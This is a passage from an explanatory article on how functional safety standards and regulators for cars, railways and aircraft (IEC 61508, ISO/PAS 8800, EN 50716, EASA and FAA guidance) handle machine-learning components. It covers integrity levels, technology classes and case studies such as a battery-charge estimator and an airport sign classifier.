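Manufacturers can still retrain the network at the factory with images from the road and send out a new frozen version. ISO/IEC recommend planning for such changes during development, including what events should trigger one and what steps to follow.

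Whether a model with a separate monitor can learn freely depends on whether it counts as level C or level D. In the robot arm example, a conventional monitor stops the arm when it moves too fast. If the learned controller changes, the arm may reach the speed limit more often, and the monitor will have to act more often. ISO/IEC give a change in the demand rate on a safety system as their example of level C, where learning in use is not allowed. To claim level D, the developers would have to show that nothing the controller learns can affect the safety function. They could show this more easily for a model that only chooses the order in which the robot does its jobs.

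### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will include the technology classes. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, lists the classes among its additions. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The draft does not include class III algorithms.

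A note in the same draft says that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This makes sense for random hardware failures, because a chip fails at the same rate whether it runs a class I library or a class III model. But it could mislead buyers, because a computer might have a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, low enough for SIL 3, and still run a network that misses one pedestrian in 200. Another note addresses this problem by stating that the standard "does not provide a final SIL statement" for part of a safety function. A supplier who advertised a "SIL 3 AI computer" would therefore be describing the computer's suitability, not the safety of what it does.

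The IEC's draft of Part 3, the software part, includes classes I, II and III in its scope and mentions TS 22440 only in a note, as a source of further details. On its face, this brings class III software into the standard, although Part 1 leaves it out and nobody knows an adequate set of methods for it.

The difference looks more like an editing error than a deliberate policy. The sentence in Part 3 runs two versions of a phrase together, and the two parts cite different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. One of the clauses that Part 1 cites instead defines "direct verification" of a software tool's output in the draft of Part 4. Either way, developers should follow the stricter wording in Part 1, because Part 3 is only for use with Part 1.

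The final text may resolve the conflict. The IEC registered Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026. The catalogue entries for Parts 1 and 3 list 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

Judging by the IEC's summary, the final Part 1 makes modest changes for AI. Its scope uses the technology classes to clarify where AI stands, and refers readers to external guidance for the rest. Both parts also clarify the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves, which should make it harder to treat "SIL 3 software" as a failure rate. Part 3 gains a separate annex on data-driven systems, but that may not mean machine learning. In the 2010 edition, the term covers ordinary programs that engineers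 configure with data, such as a railway signalling program given a station's track layout.

Most of the detailed requirements for a class II model would therefore come from TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for processes, methods and architectures, for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

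ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of the specification as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. That draft still needs revision and another vote, so the new edition of IEC 61508 could appear before the complete specification. Developers of class II models would then have a standard that accepts their technology in principle, but not all the guidance they need to comply with it.

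### Levels designed for AI

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels specifically for AI, which adjust the ordinary SIL for the complexity of the task. Engineers first separate the AI components from the conventional ones. They then assess the entropy of each AI component's inputs (roughly, how varied and unpredictable they are) and the non-determinism of its outputs (how far an input leaves the right output open). They combine these with the SIL to get an AI-SIL, which they use to choose development and verification methods.

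Information theory defines entropy as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible input. A switch with two equally likely positions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a sensor with 1,024 equally likely readings has 10 bits. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels could have up to 10,000 bits, though real pictures have far fewer because neighbouring pixels are usually alike.

High input entropy is a reasonable sign that testers cannot try every input, but it is a less reliable guide to how hard the task is. A program that checks whether a warning lamp is lit may receive the same camera images as the pedestrian detector, so its inputs have the same entropy, but it needs only a few pixels. Engineers would have to exclude the irrelevant part of the image before assessing complexity, and with a learned model they may not know which part is irrelevant.

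The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from the Japanese research institute AIST, assigns AI safety levels by risk instead of complexity. The level depends on how seriously a component's errors could harm people and how far people could avoid the harm. These levels resemble an ASIL more than a technology class. They are unrelated to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are based on capability thresholds.

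The guideline's strength is that it grades the work. ISO/IEC reproduce some of its requirements for linking the training data to the hazards, at three levels:

- At the low level, developers record the main causes that could make the system less safe, and design the data to reflect them.
- At the middle level, they also analyse the risks for the whole system with some engineering thoroughness, decide whether each needs a countermeasure, and record why they chose particular characteristics for the data.
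- At the high level, they also study earlier examinations by themselves and others, and use methods such as fault tree analysis to find further risks.

For the pedestrian detector, a team at the low level might note that darkness and rain cause misses and collect more images of both. At the middle level, it would have to explain why "uses a wheelchair" is or isn't one of the characteristics it tracks. At the high level, it would also study the failures of earlier detectors and use a fault tree to trace a collision back to possible gaps in the data. AMLAS and the requirements proposed by Salay and Czarnecki are not graded in this way. But the high level still requires documents and analyses, and a network could meet those requirements and still miss too many people.

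German experts working with the engineering association VDE have considered a numerical measure, λAI. Engineers use λ for the rate of random hardware failures, and λAI would be the corresponding rate for the AI component. It would need no new levels, because engineers could add it to the hardware rates and compare the total with the band for the SIL. Braband and Schäbe agree that the AI should use part of the failure budget, but they object that λAI has no definition.

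λAI could be defined as the number of times per hour that the function has to act, multiplied by the probability that the network then fails dangerously. That probability depends on where the network is used, so the supplier of a detector would have to state the mix of pedestrians, weather and roads to which the figure applies, much as a relay manufacturer states a temperature and load. Once defined, λAI would be useful for checking the whole function, but developers could not use it to decide how to build or verify the network.

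Another German working group, at the standards commission DKE, divides the problem into the choice of AI method, the selection of data, and the way the system reaches decisions. It has found that developers need to establish certain properties in each area, but has not yet determined how they should do so.

| Proposal | Inputs | Levels | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Type of technology and its role | Classes I to III; usage levels A1 to D | Existing standards, with additional requirements for class II |
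| Diemert and colleagues | SIL, input entropy and output non-determinism | AI-SIL | Development and verification methods that suit the AI-SIL |
| AIST | Severity of harm and how far people can avoid it | AI safety levels | Requirements in low, middle and high grades |
| λAI | Rate of dangerous AI failures | None of its own; uses the SIL bands | A total failure rate within the band |

### The boundaries of class II

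The boundaries of class II matter because developers can use the existing standards alone for a class I model but cannot use a class III model in a safety function. Critics can reasonably object that class II is vaguely defined as whatever falls between the two.

The lower boundary is manageable. A model can be in class I if engineers have a complete requirement and a proof or check that covers every input within the operating conditions. The two-neuron braking network meets this condition, but the pedestrian detector does not. Partial proofs will cause disputes, but an assessor can settle them by asking which inputs the proof leaves out.

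The boundary between classes II and III is more troublesome. Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction", and a SIL 3 function needs far more risk reduction than a SIL 1 function. The class therefore depends partly on the integrity level, although the two are supposed to be separate.

Suppose the best available detector misses one pedestrian in 200. The car with a driver can tolerate one miss in 20, so developers can plausibly find methods to show that the network is good enough, and it belongs in class II. The shuttle can tolerate only one in 1,000. If no known method improves the detector enough, and nothing else in the shuttle compensates for the shortfall, the same network belongs in class III. ISO/IEC put their camera network in class II without giving an ASIL, so their example does not show whether the methods would be enough for the shuttle.

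The example also suggests that class II is too easy to claim. ISO/IEC identify methods for each property, but do not show that the methods work. A manufacturer that wants to sell the shuttle has a strong reason to produce a similar list of methods, because the project will stop if an assessor chooses class III.

Other ratings in functional safety also rely on judgement. Engineers disagree about whether a hazard is "simply controllable" or "normally controllable", and ISO 26262 still works reasonably well. It is also sensible for class III to shrink as researchers find better methods. But a disagreement about controllability usually moves the ASIL by one step, while the choice between classes II and III decides whether the product is allowed. Developers should therefore have to state, before testing, what result would show that a method had failed for the required SIL. An independent assessor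 should then decide the class.

### Risk and the difficulty of assurance

A second scale may also lead people to confuse how dangerous a failure would be with how hard it is to show that failures are rare. For example, a relay that cuts the power to a press is easy to verify but could kill someone if it fails, while a voice assistant built on a very large neural network is hard to verify but does no harm if it plays the wrong song.

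TR 5469 mostly avoids this confusion because it gives the SIL and the technology class separately. The AI-SIL is more open to the objection because any single grade calculated from several inputs will be the same for some very different cases. A stopping-distance network in a SIL 3 function and a camera network in a SIL 1 function could get the same AI-SIL. The stopping-distance network needs a proof that its error is always small, while the camera network needs varied images and road tests. Engineers who saw only the AI-SIL would not know which to ask for.

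Diemert and colleagues are nevertheless right that both risk and difficulty should affect the amount of work. A hundred successful tests are stronger evidence for a program that takes input from three switches than for one that takes input from a camera, because the three switches have only eight possible settings. The developers of the camera program have to do more to reach the same confidence. Engineers can account for both risk and difficulty without a combined grade by using the technology class to choose the kinds of method and the SIL to choose how thoroughly to apply them.

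The usage levels in TR 5469 carry a less obvious danger. Some of them depend on how much the safety function relies on the AI, which the hazard analysis may already have considered. Level C, for example, includes any AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk.

Suppose a factory protects its robot with both a conventional light curtain and a camera network. Because of the light curtain, the analysts lower the requirement for the camera function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. If the developers then use the light curtain to justify putting the network at level C, with lighter additional requirements, they have counted the light curtain twice. The network belongs at level A1 because it is part of a safety function once the analysts rely on the camera function for SIL 1, and because it can stop the robot automatically.

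## Current rules for road vehicles, railways and aircraft

TR 5469 is guidance for every industry, but a manufacturer has to satisfy its own industry's rules. Cars, trains and aircraft all had integrity levels before anyone proposed using neural networks in them, and the hazard analysis still sets the level in all three industries. The rules for the model itself differ much more between industries. For now, only aviation regulators exclude learned models from the highest levels.

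### Three standards for one car

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to any kind of AI and any vehicle function. It adapts an older standard, ISO 26262, to address harm caused by malfunctions of the AI, and extends another, ISO 21448, to address harm caused by functional insufficiencies.

All three documents apply to the pedestrian detector, because the car relies on its camera to interpret its surroundings. Only two apply to some other functions, such as ISO's example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve the engine's performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to this controller, but ISO 21448 does not, because the controller does not have to interpret the car's surroundings.

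ISO's new specification leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards. A missed pedestrian is therefore still rated ASIL B in the car with a driver and ASIL D in the driverless shuttle. In practice, ISO has accepted the black-box argument for cars.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain which parts of a vehicle function fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and which under ISO 26262. Some components of an AI system are models, such as a trained network, while others prepare a model's input or process its output. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models in it. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, every part without AI, and the AI system's components that only process data. In the emergency brake, the code that rescales the camera image falls under ISO 26262 even though it is part of the AI system.

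Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle, divide them among its subsystems, and allocate some to the AI system. Sometimes the network can't meet a requirement, and engineers have to return it to a higher level. According to Skoglund and colleagues, this can happen because suitable data is hard to find, the network doesn't cope with new operating conditions, or the evidence is too weak to show that the network complies.

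Suppose the shuttle may miss one pedestrian in 1,000, but the best network misses one in 200. The vehicle engineers then have to cut the misses to a fifth by some other means. They could add a second sensor that finds four out of five of the people the network misses, or keep the shuttle off the roads where most of the misses occur. Engineers also revise requirements for hand-written software, but they can usually correct a known fault in the code instead, whereas revising the requirements may be the only remedy for a network's misses.

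### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for the specification to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. The specification instead offers principles for building a safety case for each project.

As CARIAD observed, the specification does not define how an AI system achieves an ASIL, so it has no counterpart to the method tables in ISO 26262.

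Leaving the gap has some merit, because nobody knows which set of methods would make a pedestrian detector good enough for ASIL D. A table prescribing one might give manufacturers false confidence. But without such a table, as with AMLAS, each manufacturer and its assessor have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Gracić and Pawelke, two engineers at CARIAD, have proposed a way to fill this gap. They add three phases to the development life cycle: data preparation, model training and deployment. The results of each phase must have defined properties, such as robustness and interpretability, which testers check with methods designed for machine learning. Gracić and Pawelke assign each method a value for its rigour, an idea taken from IEC 61508. A model achieves a higher ASIL if the methods are more effective.

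This would restore the grading that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks, but the scheme needs a pass mark for each ASIL as well as a list of methods. CARIAD reports that development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept and that it helped one team find gaps in its data, but CARIAD is describing its own scheme and gives no measurements.

### A neural network that estimates battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues show how the division of work might look in practice, using the example of estimating an electric car battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a battery that is already full. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst case, go into thermal runaway, in which the rising temperature makes the battery produce even more heat.

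Engineers traditionally estimate a battery's charge from the current flowing in and out, the voltage at rest, or a physical model of its chemistry. All of these methods are difficult because a battery's behaviour changes with temperature, age and use. The network in the study instead calculates the charge, as a single percentage, from the voltage, current and temperature at 300 successive moments.

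The first step is to separate the network from a conventional monitor. The monitor reads the voltage and temperature, and can block an estimate that might lead to thermal runaway. If the network reported 60 per cent charge while the voltage indicated a nearly full battery, the monitor would reject the estimate. Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network. The network must still meet a safety requirement for any failure the monitor can't handle.

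Next, Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a sensor. ISO 26262 lists typical ways a sensor can fail: its signal may leave the permitted range, be wrong by a constant amount, stick at a plausible value, or oscillate. It also lists measures against these failures, such as comparing two sensors. Skoglund and colleagues assign each measure to either the monitor or the network, depending on which can carry it out.

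The network's developers still have to detect failures while it is running, compare its output with expected values in prepared tests, and make sure it reacts properly to readings outside the valid range. They also have to show that the training data were suitable and, once the car is on the road, that the data still represent how people use the battery.

| Part of the work | Main standard |
|---|---|
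| Hazards of the complete vehicle function | ISO 26262 |
| Voltage and temperature monitor | ISO 26262 |
| List of sensor failures and tests of the whole system | ISO 26262 |
| Training data and robustness of the network | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Checking in service that the training data still apply | ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 does not appear in the table because the system has no camera, radar or similar sensor.

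### Stuck bits

Skoglund and colleagues then tested how corrupted readings affect the network's estimates. The computer stores each reading, scaled to between 0 and 1, as a 64-bit number. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge and compared the network's estimates with those it made from the original readings.

Faults in the voltage had the largest effect, followed by the current and then the temperature. Fixing the first eight tested bits at 1 made no difference, since they were already 1 in every reading. Fixing the next two, bits 11 and 12, had a large effect.

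In this number format, bit 12 is normally 0 for a reading between 0.5 and 1, and fixing it at 1 doubles the reading, so 0.8 becomes 1.6. For a reading between 0.25 and 0.5, bit 11 is normally 0, and fixing it at 1 multiplies the reading by four, so 0.4 also becomes 1.6. This is why a fault in bit 11 of the voltage affected the estimates only once the charge had fallen below about 44 per cent.

Both corrupted readings are above 1, so a single line of conventional code could catch them. Faults that fix a bit at 0 can be harder to catch. Fixing the first tested bit at 0 turns almost any reading into practically zero, which is still in the permitted range. Detecting this false reading would require a second sensor or a check based on how the readings depend on each other.

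Fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other data, but these errors in the temperature data affected the network's estimates least. Temperature evidently has little effect on the estimates, and nobody could have learned that from the inputs alone.

The experiment supports the case for a monitor but addresses only part of the safety question. It compares the network's estimates from corrupted data with its estimates from clean data, rather than with the battery's true charge, so a network that was always 20 percentage points too low could still get a perfect score. A stuck bit is also the kind of hardware fault that ISO 26262 already covers. The harder problem for ISO/PAS 8800 is a network producing a wrong estimate from correct readings.

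The data come from discharging at room temperature, although the worst hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to apply to charging too, since an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge would be the starting point for the next charge. They leave tests of the monitor to future work. Those tests should include a faulty voltage sensor, because the network is most sensitive to voltage and the monitor also relies on it, so if both receive the same false reading, the monitor may miss the network's error.

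Skoglund and colleagues do not assign an ASIL to the estimator, so their study shows who does which work but not how much work each level requires. The method also suits batteries better than street driving, because a battery's monitor, like the robot arm's, can measure the danger with ordinary sensors.

### Railways: a safety case in two parts

Railway engineers use SILs, and several European standards describe how to meet them. EN 50129 covers the safety of electronic signalling systems. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers railway software and grades its methods from "basic integrity" up to SIL 4.

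In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, Braband and Schäbe (2022) argue that engineers can apply existing standards of this kind to learned models instead of waiting for new ones. They consider only frozen models that make a safety decision without human help. The paper, which predates EN 50716, divides the safety case into two parts.

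One part covers the computer and the program that runs the neural network. Developers have to meet the SIL for both in the usual way. They also have to consider the training tools if these could affect safety. Braband and Schäbe expect meeting the SIL to be fairly easy, because the program only has to calculate a relatively simple formula. EN 50716 would now apply to the program.

The other part covers the network's decisions. Railway engineers set a tolerable functional failure rate for each function, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures they will accept. Braband and Schäbe assign part of this rate to the network, as they did in their earlier work, and the developers have to show that the network's dangerous failures stay within that share.

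Braband and Schäbe point out that a frozen network repeats any error it makes during validation, so the railway would knowingly put into service a system that is wrong in certain cases. The railway could exclude those cases from operation or require validation without any errors. They doubt that this requirement could be maintained after the first error in service, and conclude that the railway will probably have to tolerate some errors and the resulting hazard rate.

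This is a large change in how developers handle known faults. They are expected to remove any dangerous fault that a reviewer finds in hand-written signalling software, but they would be allowed to leave known faults in a neural network if these were rare enough.

### Why testing is enough only for SIL 1

Braband and Schäbe think developers can usually demonstrate the failure rate by testing or operating experience only at low levels, such as SIL 1. One way to collect the evidence is to run the network in the background on ordinary trains, where its decisions do not affect the train.

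Even so, if the network is allotted half of the permitted failure rate, its failure-free test has to be twice as long as a test of the whole function. A hundred trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, would need one year to complete the test for SIL 1, ten years for SIL 2 and a hundred years for SIL 3.

Braband and Schäbe warn against enlarging a small sample by copying the data. If developers have filmed 300 obstacles and the network found them all, the 3/p rule lets them claim a miss rate of at most 1 per cent. Showing the network ten copies of each film would give 3,000 successes and lower the claimed rate to 0.1 per cent, but the developers would have learned nothing new. Braband and Schäbe think simulation can help if it adds new cases, for example by recombining parts of recorded sensor data into a new object.

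For higher SILs, Braband and Schäbe expect developers to need an analytical proof based on a model of how the data arise. Such a proof is easier if physics limits what the data can look like. When a train wheel passes a sensor on the rail, for example, the shape of the signal depends on the wheel's size and speed and the sensor's design. An engineer might prove that a classifier can never confuse this signal with the one from an empty rail. There is no comparable model of everything that might lie on a railway line. They add that some other learning methods, such as support vector machines, may be easier to prove safe than neural networks because their structure is easier to explain.

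They end with a list of minimum requirements. The training and validation data must represent the operating environment, and that environment must not change. Developers need clear rules for outliers. The model must be flexible enough for the task without fitting noise. Developers must validate it on data it was not trained on, in the system where the railway will use it, and then run a qualification period before relying on it.

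The demand for an unchanging environment is the hardest to accept. A metro tunnel may come close to meeting it, but along an open line trees grow, snow falls and people build new platforms. A railway would have to decide which changes matter and watch for them, much as the car maker has to watch for new kinds of scooter.

These proposals come from two experts and have no official status. They would allow a learned model at SIL 1 and leave the higher levels open in principle, though a camera network alone could hardly reach them. Gleirscher and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about obstacle detection for freight trains. Braband and Schäbe also reported that, as of 2022, nobody had obtained approval for an AI with sole responsibility for a safety decision.

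### Aircraft: which levels are open

In aviation, the regulators have taken positions on software integrity levels. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European regulator, EASA, with the American one, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, which need approvals from both regulators.

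EASA is quoted as saying that it will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B. Initial applications must also use supervised learning completed before the model enters service. A network could therefore help with functions at level C or D, but not with functions at level A or B, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA plans to revisit these limits as the methods improve.

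The joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has the same limit. A committee of SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been writing it since 2019. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In slides from August of that year, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE lists companion documents with supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

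The FAA has not ruled out particular levels in the same way. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it recommends starting with narrow uses of low criticality, such as advice to pilots at level D, and moving to more critical uses as confidence grows. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change, and the first approvals will be for learned AI only.

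| Document | Levels A and B | Levels C and D |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Closed at first | Open to supervised learning before use |
| First edition of ARP6983/ED-324 | No guidance | Covered |
| FAA's roadmap | Not ruled out, but not the place to start | Start with level D |

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, due in 2026, would fit this framework into the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses as of 10 September. The rules were therefore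 not yet in force.

For now, EASA handles applications through special conditions for individual projects, which draw on its published guidance. EASA (2026) released the latest version for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. This version is a proposal describing what EASA is exploring, so it does not give aircraft makers permission to use such systems at level A.

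EASA's guidance also defines AI levels, which are easy to confuse with design assurance levels. EASA (2026) describes four. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without any link to a decision, level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under human oversight, and level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. Like the SAE levels for cars, the AI levels describe how work is divided between people and machines. A camera system that shows pilots where the runway is would be at AI level 1, because the pilots still fly the aircraft, but its design assurance level could be high if a misleading display might cause a crash.

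### What developers have to do for the model

Both EASA and the industry committee use the term "learning assurance" for the planned work that gives confidence in a trained model. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Engineers still assess the aircraft's hazards and assign the levels, and programmers still follow DO-178C for the code that runs the model.

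For the part in between, EASA sets objectives that DO-178C lacks. Applicants must set quality requirements for the data and check that the data meets them. They must measure performance on independent data and give numerical limits for how much worse the model may do on new inputs. If they rely on the training tools as evidence, they must qualify those tools.

Under another objective, EASA wants applicants to document every conversion of a model between the training computer and the aircraft, and to show that it has not made the model worse. Engineers usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it for a small computer with limited memory, which may round numbers more coarsely. Suppose a runway sign counts as detected when its score is at least 0.50. A sign that scored 0.503 during training might score 0.498 on the aircraft and go undetected.

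The assurance level most clearly affects the code. DO-178C still applies unchanged, so the program that runs the network has to meet many more objectives at level C than at level D. For the learning process, EASA's 2024 guidance covers proportionality in a separate part. More recently, EASA has said that the effort should match both the risk and how far people rely on the AI. For example, a tool may need no qualification if somebody checks its output fully and independently. If nobody checks the output, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

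The FAA has doubts about the whole approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the industry standard concentrates on how developers work rather than on what they install in the aircraft. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of the finished model:

- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the approved operating conditions;
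- the expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in an output;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

Applicants would set requirements for each of these and show that the installed model meets them. This addresses the main weakness of lists of methods, but showing that the requirements for a pedestrian detector are complete would be as hard as under any other scheme.

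### A neural network for choosing altitudes

The FAA's approach has already led to one agreement. Collins Aerospace makes a function that recommends the best cruising altitude to pilots. Collins replaced the usual algorithm, which needs a lot of computation, with a compact neural network. The pilots choose the altitude, so a wrong recommendation has little effect on safety, and the function is at level D.

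Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions on a single project. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network did not face looser requirements for being only one part of the software.

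They call it a valuable pathfinder, and it does show that an applicant can fit a neural network into the current rules. But it is about the easiest case one could choose because, like the network for a train's stopping distance, it replaces a calculation that engineers already know how to do. The agreement does not show how a regulator would judge a network that has to recognise something in a picture. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's account of its own success.

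### The Munich sign classifier

In a 2021 paper from the Technical University of Munich on low-criticality systems, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel reviewed the existing aircraft standards and concluded that developers could meet every objective for level D under certain assumptions about how they develop the model. They then applied this approach to a neural network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images.

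Level D is the natural place to start, because developers do not have to trace the code to detailed requirements or measure structural coverage until level C.

In 2023, the three researchers published a version of the sign classifier for level C. They used two networks of different design in parallel instead of trying to explain one network in more detail. Aircraft developers have long been able to divide a function between independent parts and give each part a lower level. For example, two parts at level D can together support a function at level C.

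The design is a good example of what the existing rules permit, but both networks may miss the same signs, such as dirty or poorly lit ones. The miss rate also depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose each network misses one sign in 100 and their errors are independent. If the system reports a sign when either network detects it, it misses one in 10,000. Requiring both to detect it would prevent some false reports, but the system would then miss about one sign in 50, twice as many as a single network.

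A regulator might also reject the division of levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA allows no reduction in level merely because a learned model is part of a larger system. If EASA applied this to the two networks, each would have to meet level C by itself, which is the difficulty the design was meant to avoid. The classifier was a case study, and no authority approved it for use in an aircraft.

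### What a certificate covers

A company that buys a component often relies on a certificate that states a SIL or ASIL. If the product contains AI, the buyer has to find out whether the assessor examined the computer, the software that runs on it, the tools, the development process or the trained model.

The supplier can usually get the first four certified under existing standards. In January 2025, for example, Nvidia announced that DriveOS 6.0, the operating system for its in-car computers, conformed to ASIL D, although the certificate had not yet been issued. The operating system's conformity is not evidence about a pedestrian detector running on it.

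A tool certificate may show that a program correctly converts a network for the car's computer, and a process certificate may show that a company can develop software for ASIL D. Neither certificate requires testing a particular network on a particular road. The agreement between Collins and the FAA, by contrast, settles which evidence would be acceptable for the altitude function.

A certificate for the model would have to specify the exact parameters, the safety function, the operating conditions, the highest permitted miss rate and how testers measured that rate. It would also lapse, at least partly, when the supplier retrained the network. If a certificate lists only an ASIL and a part number, a buyer should assume that it covers something other than the model.

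### What each industry kept and changed

| | Road vehicles | Railways | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | ASILs, and ISO 26262 for everything around the model | SILs, and existing standards for the computer and code | Design assurance levels, and DO-178C for the code |
| Added for the model | A safety case for each project | A share of the tolerable failure rate, as Braband and Schäbe propose | Learning assurance in Europe; agreements on single projects in the United States |
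| Effect of the level on the model | No fixed effect | Sets the permitted failure rate and the kind of proof | Decides whether a model is allowed at all |
| Levels closed for now | None | None, but testing is rarely enough above SIL 1 | A and B, under EASA's guidance |

Whether the same kind of camera network is acceptable could therefore depend on where it is used. Developers of a driverless shuttle may use it at ASIL D if they can persuade an assessor. For a train at SIL 3, Braband and Schäbe would ask for an analytical proof that nobody knows how to produce. EASA would not currently accept it in an aircraft at level A.

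The risks explain only part of this, since a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill just as a faulty landing system can. Aircraft makers have to convince a public authority before the aircraft may fly, and the authority can decline to consider a technology until it knows what evidence to ask for. ISO writes voluntary standards for an industry that already sells cars with neural networks in them, so barring those networks from ASIL D would have done little to remove them from the road. EASA's approach is the safest for now and the easiest to apply, because an assessor needs to know only the level. But it will also keep a network that could make flying safer out of the functions where it might help most.
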